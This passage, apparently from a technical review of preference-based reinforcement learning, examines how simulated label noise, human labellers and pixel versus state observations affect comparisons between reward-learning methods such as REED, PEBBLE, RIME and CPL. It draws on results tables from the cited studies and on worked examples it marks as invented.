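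Poor results with such labels could come from the number of errors or from which pairs are mislabeled. To separate the two, Li and colleagues measured each model's error rate against the ground-truth reward and trained another policy with uniform label noise at the same rate. The tasks were CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, and Meta-World's Soccer, which involves moving a ball into a goal.

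| Task | Model | Error rate | Return, model's labels | Return, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The first row shows why the control is useful. Although 45.8% of the model's labels were wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing, the agent learned far more from them than from uniform noise. Most of the model's mistakes were on similar images. If 90% of pairs were too close to call, and the model guessed on those and judged every obvious pair correctly, it would get 45% of all labels wrong. Uniform noise at the same rate would also mislabel 45% of the obvious pairs.

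The other rows don't show a consistent advantage. Uniform noise gave the higher return in four of the six comparisons, and no policy solved Soccer. The 32B and 72B models had only one seed each, so the differences in those four rows could easily be due to chance. The model also misjudged an obvious Soccer pair, describing the ball as out of view in an image where it was already in the goal.

### Margin noise gives each method different errors

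Margin noise is calculated from the reward model that is being trained, so two methods with the same error rate get wrong labels for different pairs. In this invented example, the teacher mislabels the one pair in three with the smallest predicted difference:

| Pair | True difference in return | Predicted by a good model | Predicted by a poor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
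| 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The good model gets a wrong label for pair 3, where the mistake hardly matters, while the poor model gets one for pair 1, where the winner should be obvious. The errors therefore do more harm to a method that starts badly, which can keep it behind. The button-press comparison between RIME and PEBBLE has this problem, so some of the change in RIME's lead may come from the methods receiving different errors.

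Targeting errors at a method's uncertain predictions is acceptable in a stress test of how badly that single method can fail. It isn't a fair way to rank methods or a realistic model of a person, who can't see the reward model's predictions.

Researchers can avoid this problem by training one reward model in a separate run, freezing it and using its predicted margins to place the errors for every method. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) does something similar for ordinary classification. It trains "rater models" on part of a clean dataset and uses them to label the rest, so that harder examples get more errors. The reference model should not come from one of the competing methods, because it and that method might misjudge the same pairs.

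The true difference in return can also serve as the reference. This is simpler, but it puts errors only on pairs with close returns, while a frozen model can also give near-even probabilities for pairs with an obvious winner.

With a fixed dataset, every method can then receive identical labels. With online data collection, the methods still submit different pairs, but the same rule determines which labels are wrong.

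Random labels below the threshold are more realistic than reversed ones, because a person who can't tell two segments apart would be right about half the time. Reversing every close label instead teaches the model the wrong order. Randomizing the labels for the closest 20% of pairs gives the same 10% error rate. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids a sharp threshold by using a temperature setting that makes flips more likely as the margin shrinks.

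### Matching error rates before comparing methods

The formulas for different noise types don't produce equal error rates on their own. This procedure matches them:

1. Choose a score for each noise type that is higher for pairs that should get more errors. Calculate it only from the segments, the ground-truth reward or a frozen reference model. Fix any settings, such as a hybrid's α, in advance.
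2. Multiply the scores by a constant c, cap the results at 1 and use them as flip probabilities. Adjust c until their average equals the target error rate. For example, if five pairs have squared distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20, the similarity scores are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.05, which average 38.5%. For a target of 20%, c is 0.52, and the flip probabilities are 52%, 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%.
3. In an online study, recalculate c for every session and method, using only pairs with a true winner. Otherwise the error rate will drift as the policies improve.
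4. Check the realised rate. With 1,000 labels and a target of 20%, independent random flips give a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Drawing an exact number of errors removes this variation. If a session is too small for a whole number, carry the remainder over to the next one.
5. Keep the budget the same at every error rate, so that extra labels don't hide the damage.
6. Record the average true difference in return for the mislabelled pairs. Two noise types can both have 20% errors when one mislabels near-ties and the other mislabels falls.
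7. Run every method with an oracle, with uniform noise and with each pair-dependent type. Then compare one method's lead over another under uniform noise with its lead under pair-dependent noise at the same rate.

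## Checking simulated labels against human labels

Suppose REED outperforms PEBBLE when a program provides the labels. To find out whether it also does so with human labels, researchers have to train both methods on both kinds of label and compare the rankings. Few studies do this, because human labels are expensive. More often, researchers test only one method with human labels, which shows how well that method works with them but can't confirm a ranking.

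### The same tasks with human and simulated labels

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested a single method, PEBBLE with a REED reward model, on three tasks for a simulated walker: standing, walking and running. Each run had ten labelling rounds in its first 190,000 steps, then trained to step 500,000 without new labels. In every round, a crowd judged 200 pairs, with 50 people per pair. They could pick either segment, call a tie or answer "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label. The researchers dropped pairs with a "cannot tell" majority, at most 27 in a round, and used 100 of the rest for each run. Other runs got their labels from an oracle. These are the normalised returns before and after the last round:

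| Task | Human, before | Simulated, before | Human, after | Simulated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Simulated and human labels led to nearly equal returns until the last round. After that, the policies trained on simulated labels had higher returns on all three tasks, with by far the largest gap on the stand task.

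The ten seeds in each condition were not independent. The crowd labelled one set of pairs per round, and each seed used its own random 100 of those pairs, so any two seeds shared at least half their labels on average. The small published spread of 0.03 in the later human returns therefore doesn't show how much those returns would change with a second crowd. Hiring a second crowd would have been expensive, because the first gave about 280,000 judgements, which would take about 310 hours at 4 seconds each.

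Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to compare two segments once both are close to the target behaviour, which is also the idea behind similarity noise. But agreement between the raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when everyone agrees), rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If the pairs had become harder to judge, agreement should have fallen. People may instead have agreed on a standard that differs from the built-in reward. That reward determines both the returns and the oracle's labels, so any such difference puts the human labels at a disadvantage.

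### What identical pairs control for

From the second round on, each policy produced its own segments, so the end-to-end results depend on the quality of both the labels and the pairs. But in the first round, no policy had received any labels yet, so Metcalf and colleagues could compare the labels alone by giving the crowd and the oracle identical pairs. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used each model to train a policy for 20,000 steps. Human labels did better on all three tasks, with 0.66 against 0.54 on stand, 0.87 against 0.69 on walk and 1.01 against 0.96 on run. The paper gives no spread for these averages, so the small gap on run could be due to chance.

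The crowd's labels matched the oracle's for 71% of pairs on stand, 75% on walk and 58% on run. Not all the mismatches on run were errors, because the crowd called some pairs ties and the oracle never did. Metcalf and colleagues think these ties explain why the human labels did better. This would fit the B-Pref result that a teacher that called close pairs equal led to better returns than the oracle.

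The test covers only the earliest behaviour. Nobody trained policies on human and simulated labels for the same pairs from the last round, where the large gap appeared. That experiment would show whether the labels themselves had become worse.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated labels are suitable for developing methods and testing their parts, though they warn that results after the final round may not carry over to people. Their evidence supports this conclusion about the labels, but they tested only one learning method, so they could not check whether simulated and human labels rank methods the same way. On the stand task, switching to human labels lowered the later return by 0.35. If another method scored 0.85 with simulated labels and lost only 0.10 from the same switch, it would rank second with simulated labels and first with human ones.

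### Studies that compare several methods

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, compared two reward models, a plain network and a transformer, on fixed datasets. About 100 paid workers with no background in robotics labelled 2,000 pairs per dataset, and a program also produced labels from the built-in reward. Three algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3BC, then trained policies on the learned rewards. These are the average scores on nine locomotion datasets, where 100 is expert performance:

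| Algorithm | Plain, simulated | Transformer, simulated | Plain, human | Transformer, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |

With IQL and CQL, the same reward model scores higher under both kinds of label, but with TD3BC, the plain network goes from 11 points ahead to 20 points behind. This change is about five times its standard error, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of that error. The order changed in four of the nine combinations of algorithm and task family, which include mazes and a robot hand. In the three besides this TD3BC case, neither reward model led by more than 7 points under either kind of label.

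Human labels don't always produce the same ranking either. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) collected human labels for four of the same datasets and also used IQL. Its transformer averaged 83.7 and its plain network 62.4. On those datasets, Yuan and colleagues' human-label results average 74.9 for the transformer and 89.5 for the plain network. The two studies used different labellers and different code, so the labels may not be the cause of the reversal, but a ranking from one group of people also needs to be repeated.

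*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports a milder change. Its method had the best average with both kinds of label, but one baseline, a transformer reward model with CQL, did much worse with simulated labels than with human ones. For language models, *AlpacaFarm* (2023) ranked training methods with simulated and human judges and found a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order. That result is encouraging, but nobody has shown the same for robot control.

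### Errors and differences of opinion

Two people may label a pair differently because one made a mistake or because they want different things. Adding raters helps only with mistakes. If each rater is independently right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. With 50 raters, almost no independent errors remain, so the crowd labels in the walker study probably contained far fewer mistakes than labels from one person per pair.

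A majority vote works less well when raters differ in skill. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, less often than the best rater alone. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) weights the votes with the spectral meta-learner, which doesn't need the true answers. This method gives more weight to raters whose votes follow everyone else's more closely. It beat the majority vote in about 90% of 300 simulated crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. The crowds had 7 to 15 raters, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%.

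The weights can also reveal a minority with a different goal. Chhan and colleagues simulated 11 raters that favoured a one-legged robot moving forward fast and four that favoured it jumping high. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups. Once the robot had learned to do both, the groups gave the same labels and the separation disappeared, so agreement between raters doesn't prove that they share a goal. Each simulated rater labelled every pair, which real crowds rarely do.

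*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used real labels from the *Uni-RLHF* crowd. Its method, also called PrefMoE, trains four reward models (experts) on top of shared layers and learns how much weight to give each expert for each segment. PrefMMT is the same network with one expert. The two did about equally well with labels from 10 people. When the labels came from 100 people, with the same number of pairs, PrefMMT did much worse than before, while PrefMoE hardly changed. A random 10 people should be about as careless as the full 100, so PrefMMT's drop looks more like an effect of people's differing standards than of their mistakes.

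The same study adapted RIME's label filter to fixed datasets. With the crowd's labels on six locomotion datasets, PrefMMT averaged 77.4 and RIME averaged 67.3. After the researchers flipped another 30% of labels at random, PrefMMT fell to 57.0 and RIME to 59.8. Adding uniform noise to human labels reversed the ranking, so such noise may be a poor substitute for human disagreement.

On five Meta-World tasks without added noise, RIME succeeded 62.5% of the time on average and a plain reward model 62.7%, so the filter made almost no difference. The *PrefMoE* paper suggests that the filter discarded labels for truly ambiguous pairs. It also says that the filter did harm on most of the three near-expert locomotion datasets, but in its own results RIME matched or beat the plain model on all of them, so this explanation needs more evidence.

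On one of the pen-turning datasets, human labels contradicted the built-in reward for 60% of pairs. Carelessness can't explain this, because guessing would contradict the reward for only 50%. The labellers may have cared about something the reward leaves out, or the data may contain a processing error. In the user study by Cao and colleagues, most labellers sometimes preferred the segment with the lower return because the other one looked clumsy.

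Asking the same person the same question twice helps separate errors from differences in standards. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) judges label quality by how consistently each person answers repeated questions, and treats differences between people as real preferences. If a person makes independent errors at rate e, their two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so someone who changes 18% of their answers has an error rate of about 10%. Two such people with the same standard should also disagree on 18% of pairs. If they disagree on 30%, the additional disagreement probably comes from different standards. The repeats should be far apart, because people who remember their first answers will look more reliable than they are.

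A simulation can also vary opinions and errors separately. In the robotics study by Kim and colleagues, each simulated user gives different weights to three features of the behaviour, and the program adds mistakes afterwards.

### What labellers believe about the agent

People may also judge a segment by what they expect the agent to do next. A fast route along a cliff is a good choice only for a driver who rarely swerves. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a faster option and a more cautious one.

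People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and counted only answers given with extremely high confidence, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in ordinary labelling.

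In an online study, labellers watch the agent improve, so their standards could shift between rounds. A simulated teacher that adds up rewards doesn't reproduce this shift, because its labels don't depend on beliefs about the agent's ability. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the agent's limitations or regularly showing them its current behaviour.

The instructions people receive also affect their labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to judge segments by summed reward or by regret, and their labels moved towards whichever rule they had learned. *Uni-RLHF* instructed workers to prefer a robot that walks normally over one that is about to fall, even if the falling robot has travelled further, so their labels partly reflect the researchers' own standard.

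### A small human check

Someone with a ranking from simulated teachers can test its main result with a few hours of labelling:

1. **Choose the conditions.** Keep at least two methods, including the proposed one and its closest rival. Use two tasks and a budget at which the methods differ clearly with an oracle. One task isn't enough. With the method in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), switching to human labels lowered the score on one walker dataset from 108.1 to 90.8 but raised it on a hopper dataset.
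2. **Fix the pairs.** Take 500 pairs per task from the logs of earlier runs, half from each method, with equal numbers from early, middle and late training. Give people and the oracle the same pairs.
3. **Collect five ratings per pair.** Allow ties and "cannot tell", and randomise which segment appears on the left. Repeat 10% of the pairs to the same person later in the session. Two tasks then need 5,500 judgements, or about six hours at 4 seconds each. Split the work among enough people to avoid fatigue, which led *CRED* (2026) to limit its user study to three conditions.
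4. **Give everyone the same information.** Use one set of instructions and one introductory video, and publish both. Don't show the returns. Cao and colleagues displayed them to help with unclear pairs, which could pull the labels towards the oracle's.
5. **Keep the raters separate.** Build five datasets that each use one rating per pair, and train two seeds of each method on every dataset. This preserves the errors of individual labellers and shows how much the result depends on who did the labelling. With ten oracle runs per method and task for comparison, the check takes 80 runs.
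6. **Report agreement.** Krippendorff's alpha has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa but allows for missing ratings. Give it for early, middle and late pairs, along with the shares of ties and "cannot tell" answers and how often people changed their answer on a repeat. Report matches with the oracle separately for pairs where the rater named a winner.
7. **Compare the leads.** Subtract one method's lead with human labels from its lead with the oracle. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.2, ten runs per condition can reliably detect only a change of more than about 0.35 on each task. A smaller change doesn't prove that the ranking holds.
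8. **Let people judge the final policies.** The built-in reward favours the oracle's labels. *RARE* (2026), which compares two methods for writing video scripts, offers a cheap model: 60 pairs of outputs, three ratings each, hidden method names, balanced order and ties allowed. Its raters reached an alpha of 0.71.

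## Comparing state vectors with pixels

People label segments by watching video, while the reward model often learns from joint angles and velocities. Because a real robot may have only a camera, researchers also test methods on images, and scores can drop sharply. Metcalf and colleagues report that on walker-walk, with 1,000 comparisons from an oracle, PEBBLE had a normalised return of 0.85 with state observations and 0.11 with pixels. Explaining such a drop requires knowing which parts of the system received images.

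### The labeller, the reward model and the policy

Three parts of the system observe the agent's behaviour, and each can receive states or images.

A simulated teacher compares segments using the true state, even when the learner receives only pixels. This keeps label quality the same for both observation types, but the labels can depend on details that the images don't show. If the camera's view is one metre wide and the image is 50 pixels wide, each pixel covers 2 cm, so a success distance of 5 cm spans only two and a half pixels. The robot's arm may also hide the object completely. When two segments look identical, the reward model can't predict the teacher's preference better than chance. If that happens with 10% of pairs, the model will get about 5% of all pairs wrong however many labels it has, even though the teacher makes no mistakes. A person watching the same images would probably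 call those pairs ties.

The cheetah's state vector has 17 numbers, one of which is close to the forward speed that determines the reward. A colour image of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 numbers, but a single image can't show speed, because a cheetah in the same pose looks the same at 1 metre per second, where the reward is 0.1, and at 6, where it is 0.6. Frame stacking solves this problem by giving the network several consecutive images at once. PEBBLE's reward model also has to learn to interpret images from the comparisons alone, and fifty comparisons of 50-step segments provide only 50 labels for 5,000 images.

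A policy that chooses actions from images may fail to keep the robot upright even if the reward model is perfect. In the online loop, such a policy also produces poor segments for the labeller to compare, which can make the reward model worse.

### Finding out which part failed

In this invented example, every score is divided by the return of a policy that receives states and trains on the true reward:

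| Reward model receives | Policy receives | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| States | States | 0.80 |
| Images | States | 0.70 |
| States | Images | 0.35 |
| Images | Images | 0.25 |

A study that switches the reward model and policy together reports only the first and last rows, which show a drop of 0.55. The middle rows show that 0.45 of this drop comes from the policy and 0.10 from the reward model, so a better way of learning rewards would recover little of it. If the two middle scores were swapped, the total drop would be the same, but the reward model would be the main problem.

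Mixed set-ups are easy to run in a simulator, which can supply both state vectors and images at every step. The *Reward Model Guide* for RLinf, a reinforcement-learning library, includes example configurations in which the policy receives states and the reward model receives images.

A normalised return depends on whether the policy in the denominator observes states or images. Suppose a policy trained on the true reward gets a return of 900 from states and 450 from images, and a policy trained on a learned reward gets 360 from images. The learned-reward policy's normalised return is 0.80 if the denominator is the image policy's return and 0.40 if it is the state policy's. The first figure measures only the loss from learning the reward, while the second also includes the difficulty of acting from images.

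Metcalf and colleagues don't say which denominator they used for their pixel results, or whether any policy received images. Some details suggest that the policies still received state vectors. The paper lists the same SAC layers for both observation types, describes an image encoder only for the reward networks, and attributes the gap to rewards "learned on" one type of observation or the other. If the policies did receive states, the drop from 0.85 to 0.11 comes from the reward model and the worse segments it led to. If they received images, the published scores can't separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of training the policy on images. Readers can check the released code.

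### What else changes with the observation

Images require an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a short vector. REED's encoder has three convolutional layers, which detect small local patterns, each followed by a step that halves the image's width and height. A final layer outputs 17 numbers for the cheetah and 78 for the quadruped, the same lengths REED uses for encoded states.

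The images were 50 by 50 pixels, in colour for the DeepMind tasks and in greyscale for Meta-World. Greyscale can make an object hard to distinguish from a background of similar brightness, so the use of colour could explain some of the difference between the locomotion and manipulation results. The paper doesn't mention frame stacking. If the reward model received single images, it could only estimate the cheetah's speed from its pose and action, which might partly explain the very low scores on cheetah-run.

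Metcalf and colleagues also used different settings to train REED's prediction task on images:

| Setting | Walker and cheetah, states | Walker and cheetah, images | Button press, states | Button press, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Passes per update | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Batch size | 12 | 256 | 128 | 256 |
| Optimiser | SGD | Adam | Adam | Adam |
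| Steps ahead predicted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

On the button press task, REED predicted one step ahead with states and five steps ahead with images. Metcalf and colleagues chose the longer gap because consecutive Meta-World images hardly differ. On sweep into, they also trained on the prediction task only at every fifth update of the reward model, to avoid overfitting.

Retuning is reasonable, since good settings for states may be bad for images, but it means that the experiments differ in more than observation type. For example, Distillation REED collapsed on the manipulation tasks with states but not with images, possibly because the stored images were less alike than the stored state vectors. Their average cosine similarity was 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the state vectors. The larger batches or longer prediction gap used with images might also have prevented the collapse. Running the state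 experiments with the image settings would help to separate these explanations.

The paper lists image-specific settings for REED's prediction task but none for PEBBLE, so the baseline may have had less tuning for images.

### REED's pixel results

These are the normalised returns on the locomotion tasks, with an oracle and ten seeds per condition:

| Task | Method | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
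|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | PEBBLE | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Walker-walk | Contrastive REED | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Quadruped-walk | PEBBLE | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Quadruped-walk | Contrastive REED | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Cheetah-run | PEBBLE | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Cheetah-run | Contrastive REED | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

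PEBBLE fails on walker-walk and cheetah-run. On walker-walk, 20 times as many comparisons raise its score only from 0.06 to 0.11. REED is clearly better there, but the number of labels it saves can't be worked out from the scores. As Metcalf and colleagues write, REED beats PEBBLE on all three tasks with a tenth of the comparisons. However, on walker-walk REED with 50 comparisons also beats PEBBLE with 1,000, and nothing in the results suggests that PEBBLE would match it with more comparisons. PEBBLE's main difficulty seems to be interpreting the images, since adding an image-augmentation task raised its score with 1,000 comparisons to 0.46 without any extra labels.

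Ratios are also misleading when the baseline scores close to zero. On cheetah-run with 500 comparisons, REED scores 0.23 and PEBBLE scores 0.02. REED's score is more than 11 times PEBBLE's, but neither agent runs well.

Quadruped-walk with 1,000 comparisons is a better test because PEBBLE has learned something by then. REED leads by 0.24, about four times the standard error. For the same task with 500 comparisons, the paper's discussion appears to give PEBBLE's score as 36%, but two appendix tables list it as 0.23, which is the figure to use.

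The manipulation results cover six tasks. These are averages over budgets of 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons:

| Task | PEBBLE | Distillation REED | Contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Sweep into | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Drawer open | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Drawer close | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Window open | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Door open | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

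On every task, both versions of REED with 5,000 comparisons matched or beat PEBBLE with 20,000. Two tasks add little to this evidence. PEBBLE never scored above 0.10 on the sweep into task, and extra labels did not visibly help it on the drawer close task, where it scored 0.93 with the smallest budget and 0.86 with the largest.

#### Does REED help more with images?

Five tasks have results for both observation types. The next table averages Contrastive REED's advantage over PEBBLE across the four budgets that the two sets of results share, first as a difference in score and then as a ratio:

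| Task | Difference, states | Difference, images | Ratio, states | Ratio, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.38 | 0.35 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| Button press | 0.03 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Sweep into | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The ratio of REED's score to PEBBLE's is higher with images than with state vectors on all five tasks, mainly because PEBBLE scores so low with images. The difference between their scores is larger with images on two tasks and smaller on three, and only the change on walker-walk is more than twice its standard error. These results support using REED with either type of observation, but they don't show that it is especially suited to images.

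### The same segments as states and images

In an online study, changing the observation type also changes the policy, and therefore the segments the teacher labels. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues avoided this in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) by using fixed datasets from six Meta-World tasks. They rendered the same data as 64 by 64 images, so the segments and labels didn't change.

Their method, CPL, has no reward model. It assumes that people judge segments by regret, and it trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Each segment gets the score

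score(A) = sum over steps t of γ^t × α × log π(action at t, given the observation at t)

Here π is the policy's probability of taking the action, γ is a discount factor and α is a scaling constant. CPL puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula instead of summed rewards, so training makes the actions in preferred segments more likely. This works because, in a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied behaviour, α × log π for the best policy equals the action's advantage, which is the negative of its regret.

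The main baseline, P-IQL, learns a reward model and then trains a policy with IQL. A simpler baseline, supervised fine-tuning, just copies the preferred segments. Hejna and colleagues tested two kinds of dataset. The dense one had 2,500 segments with every pair compared, and the sparse one had 20,000 segments that each appeared in one comparison. These are average success rates over the six tasks, in percent:

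| Dataset | Method | States | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Supervised fine-tuning | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Dense | P-IQL | 56.2 | 61.5 |
| Dense | CPL | 66.6 | 64.5 |
| Sparse | Supervised fine-tuning | 51.4 | 53.9 |
| Sparse | P-IQL | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Sparse | CPL | 67.9 | 65.4 |

Images did not cause a collapse like PEBBLE's. Supervised fine-tuning did slightly better with images than with states, so a policy could learn to act from these images. P-IQL also improved with images, and CPL's lead over it shrank from about 10 points to 3 on the dense data and from about 5 points to less than 1 on the sparse data.

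P-IQL may have improved with images because of data augmentation, rather than because images contain more useful information. Hejna and colleagues shifted the images randomly during training, which has no equivalent for state vectors, and they suggest that this helped P-IQL. An image run without the random shifts would show how much of the improvement came from them. They also trained CPL on images with a modified loss that uses every possible comparison within a batch. The state results average four seeds and the image results three.

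The dense dataset has about 3.1 million comparisons but an eighth as many segments as the sparse one, so the two differ in more than comparisons per segment. To isolate density, Hejna and colleagues also tested 5,000 segments with between 2 and 16 comparisons per segment. More comparisons helped CPL on every task except plate slide, while P-IQL changed less and sometimes got worse. They had tuned both methods with 10,000 comparisons, and P-IQL's reward model no longer fitted the larger datasets well. This experiment used only state vectors, so it can't show whether density matters more with images.

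Training time is another reason image studies tend to have fewer seeds. On one graphics card, 200,000 training steps from images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 hours with P-IQL.

### Using a pretrained encoder

A reward model can take its input from a network already trained on other images, so it doesn't have to learn to interpret images from preference data. Zhou and Biyik gave PreferenceEKF the vectors from such a network, called embeddings, because the computation needed for the method's update grows with the cube of the observation's size. Going from 17 numbers to 7,500 would multiply that computation by about 86 million. They describe the results with embeddings as promising.

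Pretrained embeddings make it easier to study how well a method uses labels, because the reward model doesn't also have to learn vision. But a method that works with embeddings may not work on raw pixels, and the embeddings may leave out small details, such as whether an object is 4 cm or 6 cm from its goal. A study should treat states, raw pixels and pretrained embeddings as separate observation types.

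PreferenceEKF normally starts from a set of labels that are not counted in the label budget, and the size of this set needs checking too. If the image version starts with more labels than the state version, the two differ in both observation type and budget, so the results can't be used to measure how much the images matter.

The study's main measure, how well a reward model predicts held-out labels, is useful for comparing observation types because it doesn't involve a policy. If a reward model trained on images predicts the labels as well as one trained on states, but the image-based agent fails, the failure probably comes from the policy.

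### State vectors with irrelevant features

A state vector with useless numbers added is an intermediate case between a clean state vector and an image. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025) added random features until they made up 90% of the vector on walker-walk and cheetah-run and 70% on humanoid-stand. On cheetah-run, this increased the vector from 17 numbers to 170. The paper calls these features noise, but they are separate from any noise in the preference labels, which come from a simulated teacher.

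Their method, R2N, tries to connect the reward model only to the useful features:

1. Before training, remove a random share of the connections between the inputs and the network's first layer.
2. At regular intervals, remove some of the remaining connections, choosing those with weights closest to zero.
3. Add the same number of new connections in the places where they would reduce the loss fastest.

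The policy's networks get a similar treatment. With 14 seeds, adding R2N to PEBBLE improved both learning speed and final return, and this combination was the only method that did well on all three tasks. In a second comparison with five seeds, it also beat two other ways of limiting a network's connections or weights. It had a smaller advantage over a version of PEBBLE that removes connections at random and never moves them, and the paper reports that advantage only for cheetah-run and humanoid-stand. On walker-walk, much of the benefit may therefore come from having fewer connections, regardless of which ones remain.

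R2N changes both the reward model and the policy, so its advantage over PEBBLE could come from either change or both. Testing each change alone would separate their effects.

Padded state vectors test whether a method can find a few useful inputs among many. They don't test whether it can extract a position or speed from an image, because the vector still contains those numbers, always in the same place. A pixel may show the robot's leg at one moment and the floor at the next, so a network can't solve the problem by ignoring certain pixels. Success with padded vectors is therefore only weak evidence that a method will work with images. Failure is more informative, and the test takes little compute, so researchers can run it first.

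### Combining images with wrong labels

REED's pixel experiments all used an oracle, so they don't show how much wrong labels harm learning from images. A fixed dataset makes this easier to test, because researchers can save each segment as both states and images, then flip the same labels in both versions. An online study can't guarantee the same error rate or the same mislabelled pairs.

The first measurement should be how often each reward model picks the right winner in held-out pairs with correct labels. In this invented example, both types of observation use the same 1,000 comparisons:

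| Reward model receives | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, 20% wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Images | 76% | 66% | 10 points |

Wrong labels lowered accuracy by 6 points more with images than with state vectors. If the image model had started at 55%, its accuracy could have dropped only about 5 points, since guessing gives 50%. Measuring the effect of wrong labels would then require more comparisons or a pretrained encoder.

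The next step is to train policies on the reward models, giving every policy state vectors as input, to see whether the lost accuracy leads to worse behaviour. Giving the policies images as well makes sense only after that.

People who label videos are more likely to make mistakes on pairs of segments that look alike on camera. Flipping labels at random is a reasonable start, but it doesn't reproduce this pattern. Such pairs can have very different returns, for instance when the arm hides an object that has reached its goal in only one segment. A frozen reference model trained on images could identify these pairs, while one trained on states would classify them as easy to label.

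## Isolating what the method itself contributes

REED is meant to beat PEBBLE because its reward model learns how the environment responds to actions. But REED also has a different network, trains on more data, uses more computing time and has settings chosen for each task. Any of these could raise its score. Each is a rival explanation, and testing one takes a run that changes only that part:

| Rival explanation | Run that tests it | In the REED study? |
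|---|---|---|
| The new network is better | PEBBLE with REED's network and no prediction task | Yes, with states on four tasks |
| Any auxiliary task would help | The same network with a task unrelated to dynamics | Yes, with pixels on three tasks |
| The reward model sees more data | REED's prediction task on labelled segments only | No |
| The agent explores more before the first labels | The same exploration phase for both methods | Yes |
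| The teacher labels more useful pairs | Both reward models trained on the same comparisons | No |
| The method uses more computing | PEBBLE with the same computing time | No |
| The method had more tuning | The same tuning effort for both methods | No |

### The network

PEBBLE's reward model joins the state and action into one vector and feeds it to the network. REED's prediction task has to compare encoded states, so its network encodes the state and the action separately before joining them. Metcalf and colleagues tested PEBBLE with this new network but without the prediction task. These are the scores with an oracle and state observations, averaged over the budgets they tested:

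| Task | Budgets | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with REED's network | Contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 250 to 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Quadruped-walk | 250 to 2,000 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| Button press | 2,500 to 20,000 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Sweep into | 2,500 to 20,000 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

On walker-walk with 500 labels, PEBBLE scores 0.74, PEBBLE with the new network scores 0.68, and Contrastive REED scores 0.90. The new network on its own lowers the score slightly, so it can't explain Contrastive REED's gain over PEBBLE. Adding the prediction task to the same network raises the score by 0.22, about three times the standard error.

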